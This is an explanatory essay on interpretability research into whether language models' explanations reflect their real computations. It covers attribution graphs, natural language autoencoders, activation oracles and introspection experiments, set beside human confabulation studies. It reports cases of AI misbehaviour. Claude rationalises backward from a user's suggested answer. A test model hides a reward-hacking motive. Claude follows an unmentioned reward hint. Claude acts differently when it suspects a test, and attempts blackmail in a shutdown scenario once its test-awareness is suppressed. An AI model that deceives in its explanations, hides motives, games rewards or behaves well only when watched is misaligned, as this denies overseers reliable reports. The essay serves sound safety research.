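where a_s is how active s is and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. Adding up all the edges that lead into t gives its total input. A full graph can have millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes that have the least influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

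*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its simplest example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

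The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". The output changed to what the new content implied, as in the experiment with Wug and Fep.

### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by several parallel routes. On one route, features for numbers near 36 and 59 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On another, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two routes determine the answer, because 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

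Ameisen and colleagues tested whether separate routes handle the answer's size and its last digit by suppressing features on one route at a time. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which kept the original first digit but had the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits, but both results support the idea of separate routes.

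The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore seems to help the model add, rather than only making it write 5 after certain sums.

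The researchers then asked Claude for 36 + 59 in a conversation, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for its answer of 95 contained the same features and parallel routes as before.

Claude's explanation is partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9. But it leaves out the estimate of the sum's size and includes a carried 1 that the researchers did not find. Like the model that cites Pythagoras after using the area formula, Claude describes a sound method that it did not use. This could matter to someone trying to predict Claude's mistakes. If the estimate were 102 instead of 92, Claude might answer 105, an error that forgetting to carry would not produce.

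Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the method taught in schools. Training also produced the parallel routes Claude uses to add, but did not require its explanations to match them.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the addition case, Claude explained its answer afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues also examined steps that Claude wrote before answering. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude finding the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot work out directly. In one version, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Claude was probably guessing.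 However, the researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method missed.

In the other version, the user mentioned having worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and arrived at 4. According to the graph, it had obtained the 0.8 by taking the user's 4 and dividing by 5. (The cosine is really about 0.755, if the angle is in radians.)

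Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers varied the user's suggestion, Claude's steps always ended at the suggested answer in the cosine problem, but in the square root problem Claude always found the correct root and answer, despite some second-guessing.

Unlike the hint experiments, the graph shows how the suggestion had its effect. Claude chose an intermediate value that would lead to 4, rather than ignoring its written steps and copying the 4 at the end. Tests that alter a written step could easily miss this. If someone changed the 0.8, Claude might well multiply the new number by 5 and give a different answer, so the step would seem to be a real part of the reasoning. It would be, in the sense that the answer depended on it, but Claude had derived the step from the conclusion it was supposed to support.

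The researchers chose these problems with a clear guess about what they would find. The cases are good evidence that people can use a graph to tell a calculation from a rationalization, but they don't show how often this would work when nobody knows what to look for.

### What the graphs miss

The graph of the cosine problem does not show why Claude attended to the user's answer. This limitation is general, because the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active just after the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. This gap matters because much of the research on unmentioned hints uses multiple-choice questions.

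The correction terms are another gap, because nobody can interpret them. When the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction term, so they could not trace what had led Claude to refuse.

A graph also shows only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Claude has features that promote replying that it can't answer, and these are active by default in conversations. Features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, switch them off. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the familiarity features for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, Claude named a sport for him. To understand such an invented answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, and an ordinary graph leaves those features out.

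The labels can be wrong too. The researchers at first relied on examples of text and mislabeled the feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for any sum that ends in 5. They corrected the label by testing the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete test exists for features that concern refusals or flattery, so mistakes in their labels are harder to catch.

A graph predicts the effects of some interventions better than others. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for those many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. A route confirmed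 by an intervention is therefore good evidence of how the model reached one answer, but a route's absence from a graph is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use it. The researchers themselves warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation.

### Turning activations into text

Even when the method works, a trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool whose output anyone can read. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English.

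The tool consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. The researchers train the pair to minimise the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to restore h. They report success as the fraction of variance explained:

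FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than predicting the average every time, and a score of 1 means it restores every activation perfectly.

Untrained copies of a model write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginning of a text and lists what a language model would probably be thinking about at that point. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor to rebuild the activation from the list. After this stage, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4. They then reward the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, and penalize it for drifting too far from its earlier style. For three Claude models, the final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

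The training loss does not require a description to be true, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. The two models could develop a private code, in which the words carry information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader would not see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing each description into two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but condensing also removes information. In early experiments without a warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose.

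The checks are good evidence against a code that relies on exact wording or order. They are weaker evidence against a code that relies on false claims, because paraphrasing or translating a false claim preserves it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small artificial experiments where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer made false statements that its reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on them far less, so the code was private to the original pair. Standard training can therefore produce such codes, but these experiments don't show that the Claude versions contain any.

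### Three results from Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, a user asked Claude to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it ran the code and then relied on this stored answer.

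An attribution graph supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while Claude read the original problem, and they influenced its reply more than a feature for the tool's 92 did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The second conclusion is less secure because it depends on when certain words appeared in the descriptions, and the graph confirmed only where the number came from.

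The second result comes from asking Claude for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without further instructions, Claude always gave an odd number. The researchers then added a line of code to the system prompt (the developer's instructions) indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude now almost always gave an even number, and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions included both the reward and a suspicion that the situation was a test.

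To check whether this information affected the choice, the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. The procedure has three steps:

1. The reconstructor turns the original description and the edited one into activations.
2. Subtracting the first activation from the second gives a direction, Δ, that represents the edit.
3. The researchers add Δ, at a chosen strength, to Claude's own activation at one token of the system prompt and let Claude answer.

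Claude gave odd numbers much more often after this change, and more often than when the researchers added a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief Claude held before it chose. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and on small numerical details of how the model ran, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Claude.

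Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, propose a weaker reading. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so Claude may have reacted much as it would to a prompt that announced a penalty for even numbers. In that case, the state that the researchers altered affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of number. Šekrst and Geld seem right that the experiment doesn't justify the word "belief". The reward still influenced the answer, as the comparison of Claude's answers with and without the extra line had already shown.

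In the third result, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it begins the second line. The verbalizer's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese, and added the resulting direction to the activation. Opus 4.6 then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other endings were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

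As the researchers point out, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely whether or not Claude had a plan. The edit about rewards is better evidence that the content matters, because replacing "reward" with "penalty" made Claude switch from even numbers to odd ones. The modest success rate may also mean that the plan matters more at a different layer, since each of these verbalizers reads only one, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

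### True themes and false details

The descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true.

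Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction of the activation more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be of much use for judging a single claim. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims made by a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and replaced each with a false alternative. This clearly worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive, but reconstruction seems to have depended mainly on the general subject of the text.

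*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic test on the same Qwen model. The researchers asked Claude to fill the warm-start descriptions with false statements. After full training, the autoencoder had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with an ordinary warm start, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6%. One likely reason the FVE barely fell is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this word is especially useful for reconstruction. The low rates of plausible claims for Qwen may not be typical of larger models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims despite a lower FVE (0.61), so a high FVE does not guarantee that the claims are true.

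A reader cannot check a claim about what the model believes by looking at the text, as they can with a claim about the text itself. In one safety test, Claude learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude decided not to blackmail him, and in one transcript it wrote nothing to suggest that it suspected a test. The verbalizer, however, described a suspicion that someone had constructed the scenario to manipulate the model.

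The researchers could not observe whether Claude believed it was being tested, so they checked whether descriptions of that belief became more or less common when expected. The descriptions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude's own text never mentioned a test. They appeared in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. Making the test questions more realistic tended to reduce them. Adding a direction associated with being tested made them more common, and subtracting it made them less common.

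These results show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this something need not be a belief about being tested. A state that tracked only the artificial style of a prompt, or the typical format of a benchmark, would pass the same checks. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need cases where only one of them should be present, such as an artificial-looking prompt accompanied by good evidence that it is real.

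Researchers can check a method better on a model with a planted secret, because they know the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the automated judge that scores answers during training, and to hide this motive. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that this would raise its score. AI agents that investigated the model with a natural language autoencoder could identify the motive without seeing any of the model's training data. Agents with an older tool for finding features could not do so reliably.

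This is some of the best evidence that the descriptions can contain a motive that a model conceals in its own explanations. It does not quite show that the motive was in the activations, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the secretive model and might have supplied some of this knowledge from its own weights. The choice of layer also mattered. Verbalizers for a later layer often named particular habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

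### Asking questions about an activation

A verbalizer's description may leave out what a researcher wants to know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples with known answers to train language models to answer specific questions about another model's activations, such as whether a text is positive. They then tested these "oracles" on models with secrets. In one set of tests, 20 versions of a Gemma model each gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

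The question put to an oracle can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that simply rewording the question could shift their scores by about 10%. One oracle gave a confident but made-up account of memorable brand names when the conversation was about bypassing electronic locks. They consider such fabrications harder to recognise than a verbalizer's, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues also report false and vague answers in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), and they improved their oracles' abilities only marginally.

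Oracles do not normally indicate how likely their answers are to be right. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that when an oracle answers in its own words, the best guide to this likelihood is the agreement among 20 of its answers. They tested this on secret words, where the correct answer is known. For a question about motives, agreement would be weaker evidence if the oracle tended to give the same plausible explanation each time.

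Oracles and verbalizers might also work out what a model was reading and then guess what it would think. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a trained model could restore an input text almost word for word from its full set of activations, but only roughly from a single one. An oracle with the full set could answer many questions as a well-informed reader would, without detecting anything about the model's internal process. The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates the two steps. It first reconstructs the text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions about that text. Errors are easier to find because people can inspect the reconstructed text, but the answers are more about the text than about the model.

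Comparing two models on the same prompt helps with this problem, because subtracting one set of activations from the other removes much of what they share. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared models that had a secret word they did not reveal with the original models they came from. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models that had one. Since both models received the same prompt, a guess from the prompt alone would not explain this result. However, the method requires a suitable model for comparison, and there may be none when someone wants to know why an ordinary model gave a particular answer.

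### Is a translated activation a second justification?

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes the tool as a method "that does speak for itself—literally". Šekrst and Geld think this wording encourages people to accept the descriptions as testimony about a model's thoughts. They distinguish between identifying a state and explaining what it does. For example, a verbalizer might describe a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the second part could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

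Their conclusion is sound for claims about a state's role, which matter most to someone looking for a reason. A description of this kind is new text that a language model writes about why a model did something, so it needs its own test, just as the model's own explanation does. The warm start is another reason for caution, because Claude wrote those first descriptions by guessing what a language model would be thinking. The verbalizer therefore began by learning to write plausible accounts, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to write about carrying the one.

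The verbalizer has some advantages over a model that explains itself. It receives the activation from the moment in question, while a model that looks back on its answer may have only the text of the conversation. Its training also rewards it for conveying what distinguishes one activation from another, not for satisfying a user. Its descriptions are therefore worth taking seriously as hypotheses. In the rigged tool case, a description led the researchers to a stored answer that Claude's reply gave no hint of. In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions showed a fixation on the user's supposed native language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

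The main evidence came from an attribution graph in one case and the training data in the other, not from the description. An intervention can provide similar evidence if the original model's output changes in the specific way the description predicts. The switch from Austin to Sacramento meets this standard well. The switch from even numbers to odd ones meets it in part, since it shows that the altered state mattered but not what kind of state it was. Whether a more complete account of the mechanism could settle that is partly a philosophical question.

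Šekrst and Geld point out that independent evidence is hardest to get where people most want the verbalizer to work. Researchers can plant a secret motive in a test model and check whether the verbalizer describes it, but for a model in ordinary use, nobody has a known answer to check against. The absence of a worrying description is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. On the blackmail test, Claude wrote about its suspicions more often than they appeared in the verbalizer's descriptions. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the suspicion was missing even from descriptions taken next to the words in which Claude stated it.

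## Can people or models know the reasons for their own answers?

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added numbers using the method taught in schools, although it had used a different one. People also often misdescribe how they reached an answer, and psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. Some philosophers infer that we should not demand better explanations from machines than we accept from each other.

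### How people explain their own choices

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Of these shoppers, 40% preferred the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had any effect. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words before naming a brand of detergent. One pair, "ocean" and "moon", was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Cues of this kind doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Instead of mentioning the word pairs, the students said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

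Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain them using common theories about why anyone would judge that way. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by varying a few facts in a job applicant's file, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants rated the applicant and estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. People who had not read the file guessed how such facts would influence someone's ratings. The guesses closely matched the participants' own reports, and both were mostly wrong, except about what had affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence.

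Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the researchers could detect these effects only by comparing groups, while each participant knew only their own case. For example, if the detergent cue raised the share of students naming Tide from 10% to 20%, about half of those who named it would have done so anyway, and some of them may have been right to give their mothers as the reason. The hint experiments on language models are less open to this objection because researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint.

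Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) also questioned the stocking experiment. Shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and, finding no difference, favoured one of the last they had looked at. If so, position caused the choice only indirectly and was not the shopper's reason for it, so a shopper could be right to deny having considered it.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Their explanations of the swapped choices were about as detailed and confident as their explanations of real ones, and some cited features that only the rejected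 face had, such as earrings.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made. It is weaker evidence about how well they explain choices they did make. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated it in 2013, but had an interviewer carefully guide participants through describing how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected 80% of the swaps involving those choices, so some of the original failures may have come from careless recall rather than a complete lack of access to their reasons.

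A famous example of confabulation comes from P.S., a patient whom Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. His right hand then pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The left half of his brain had not seen the snow, and when the researchers asked why he chose those pictures, he said that the claw goes with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

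Such reports come from very few patients, all with serious epilepsy, and are mostly anecdotes without error rates. Yair Pinto and colleagues also found in 2017 that two split-brain patients could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, but could not compare what appeared on the two sides. The speaking half may therefore be less isolated than the story of the shovel suggests. The story still illustrates how someone can fill a gap in their information with a plausible reason without noticing.

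### Do we hold machines to a double standard?

Zerilli argues that machines should by default meet the same standard as a town council, since people are opaque too. The psychological experiments support that premise, but they give weaker support to the conclusion, because someone who took them seriously might respond by trusting people's reasons less.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* replies that people's stated reasons do more than describe past decisions, because people often regulate their later thoughts and actions to fit the reasons they have given. The corrupt Chancellor, having told parliament that she cares about children's health, may feel bound to support a tax on sugary cereals that brings her husband nothing. Her stated reason would still be false for the first tax, but it would help others predict her support for the second. A tool that lists the inputs behind a credit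 score has no such effect on the next score. People who read its output as they would a colleague's reasons may therefore expect a consistency that the system does not have.

There is some evidence that people regulate themselves in this way even when the reason is false. In a later choice blindness study by Johansson and colleagues, participants who chose between the same faces again tended to favour the ones the experimenter had wrongly told them they preferred. But people do not always act on the reasons they give, and how much a stated reason constrains someone probably depends on who is listening and how much the person would have to give up to act on it.

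Language models fall somewhere between the Chancellor and the credit tool. Suppose a coding agent writes that it left the tests unchanged when repairing a program because the tests define the task. That sentence can influence what the agent does for the rest of the conversation, but it can influence a new conversation only if the developer has stored it or trained the model on it.

### What would count as self-knowledge in a model?

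A model that explains itself correctly might only be applying a good general theory of language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore asks whether models have privileged access, meaning access to their own states that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. Nisbett and Bellows applied much the same standard to people when they compared participants with outsiders.

Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model predicted it, which suggests that the first used information the records did not contain. Song and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and compared these judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences.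 A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that models' own explanations had a small advantage over those of other models, which is some evidence that models have self-knowledge.

Even a clear advantage at predicting its own answers would not mean that a model knows its reasons for them. It could predict an answer by working out part of the problem. Similarly, a person can predict that they will order coffee without knowing why they prefer it to tea.

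### Planting a thought and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection. A model's description of its state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. The influence must be internal, which rules out a model inferring its state from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must register that it is in the state, not just produce a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet the last condition.

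In the main experiment, Lindsey injected concepts into Claude's activations. For example, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on a text in capital letters, subtracted those on a control text, and added the difference to Claude's activations in another conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told Claude that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one. With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In the capital letters case, Claude wrote that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

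A 20% success rate would mean little if models often reported injected thoughts when there were none. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that the production models in Lindsey's study raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below 20%.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a harder version, in which researchers remove the injection before they ask about it. The model then has to use what remains in its stored results for earlier tokens. At first it answered yes in 0.3% of trials with an injection and 0.2% of trials without one. When the researchers added an explanation of how a model could have access to its earlier states, the first figure rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A standard measure of detection is

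d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means no ability to tell the two cases apart. The added explanation raises d′ from about 0.1 to about 2.2. The model therefore had information about the injection that a plain question hardly brought out.

Detecting an injection is also different from naming the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that a model can unsurprisingly produce the word "bread" when researchers add a "bread" direction in a late layer. To answer yes or no to whether a concept was injected, the model has to judge whether its state fits the context. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that two large open models tended to detect an injection before they identified the concept, and that their wrong guesses came earlier in the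 response than their right ones. The models seemed able to detect that something was unusual before they could identify it.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* cites evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input. They may therefore have only a general ability to detect anything odd, which is useful but is not the same as observing their own thoughts. Lindsey also warns that the details models add, such as that a thought felt "overly intense", may be made up.

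Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the question of reasons. Researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude called it an accident. But when they also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer apparently depended on those earlier activations and not just on the text of the conversation. The answer was also wrong, because Claude, like Johansson's participants, accepted someone else's choice as its own, although in this case the researchers had also altered those activations.

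### The Jacobian lens

If a model can report some of its internal states, researchers would like to know which ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for this in July 2026, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes, either at once or later on. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

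J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_{final,t′} is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative, a matrix known as a Jacobian, gives the effect of a small change in the first on the second. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects that depend on one particular context. To read a new activation, the researchers compute

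lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The function "norm" rescales the result, W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation would make the model more likely to write in an average context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list from the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

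The lens assigns each token a direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as everything that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can jointly represent. J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

The J-space affects what Claude reports. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" topped the list just before it answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, Claude answered "Rugby". They also split the representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up 6–7% of a typical representation, but swapping it put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger outside part.

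The same small part also mattered for reasoning. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unstated step, swapping that step led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer implied by the new step in 70% of cases. The researchers then used a larger set of questions and representations they had found without the lens, again separating the part inside the J-space from the part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while swapping the part outside did so in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

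One representation can also serve several tasks. When researchers replaced Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. But such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, mostly where the original concept was already strongly present. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that far more parts of the network read from and write to these patterns than to ordinary ones, in places about a hundred times as many.

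These results suggest how models could report their own reasoning accurately. If the representation of "spider" both leads to the answer and can be reported, a model that names the spider as its intermediate step may not be guessing. The J-space also seems to help Claude notice injected concepts. When the researchers disabled the 1% of attention components in these layers that best relay J-space content between positions, Claude reported an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%.

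### What a model uses but does not report

Most of the network's activity lies outside the J-space, and some of it uses the same information for other purposes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages and swapped the language represented in the J-space for another. When they swapped Spanish for French, Claude said the Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

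In a second test, Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not change where Claude ended the line. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared there and Claude answered correctly, but the same swap changed its answer. Claude could therefore bring the length into the J-space when asked, but did not need it there to choose where to break the line.

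The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words that Claude was about to write. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Claude classified the sentiment of a text, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps contained intermediate results that would otherwise have had to be held in the J-space.

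The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the experiments, compare this with human introspection in their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They write that people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thought. Someone can usually say how they worked out a restaurant bill, but not how they recognised the waiter. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that Claude's mistaken account of its addition may reflect a similar division, though they note that the evidence is still thin. Their suggestion is plausible because fast, well-practised calculations seem to bypass the J-space.

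A model's text can also omit something that is in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found questions on which Claude had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and wrote the start of its reply to favor the option it liked less. The word "BUT" then became prominent in the J-space, but Claude still argued for that option in 88% of cases and never argued for the one it preferred. When the researchers instead began the reply with a factual error, or with an opinion that plainly did not suit the person described, Claude nearly always corrected itself or stopped. This resembles choice blindness, except that Claude's activations contained a sign of conflict that was absent from its text.

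### How far to trust the lens

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work in the same collection and reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results. The main evidence is that swapping a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer changes the answer in the predicted way, which is hard to explain otherwise. But Nanda regards the J-lens as an approximation to that memory. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the averaging introduces errors. It also shows which variables a model holds but not how the model computes or uses them.

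The same word may play different roles in the J-space, and the word alone does not show which. This is a serious limit for anyone looking for reasons. In one audit, the word "fake" appeared when Claude read search results that someone had fabricated. In another, it appeared when Claude itself was about to fabricate a software bug. The first seems to reflect a judgement about the input and the second a plan.

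In an experiment on blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of responses and never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of responses and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most responses, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Its suspicion of a test apparently contributed to its good behaviour, but Nanda also cautions that the intervention may have worked mainly by stopping Claude from writing words like "test", which would have affected everything it wrote afterwards.

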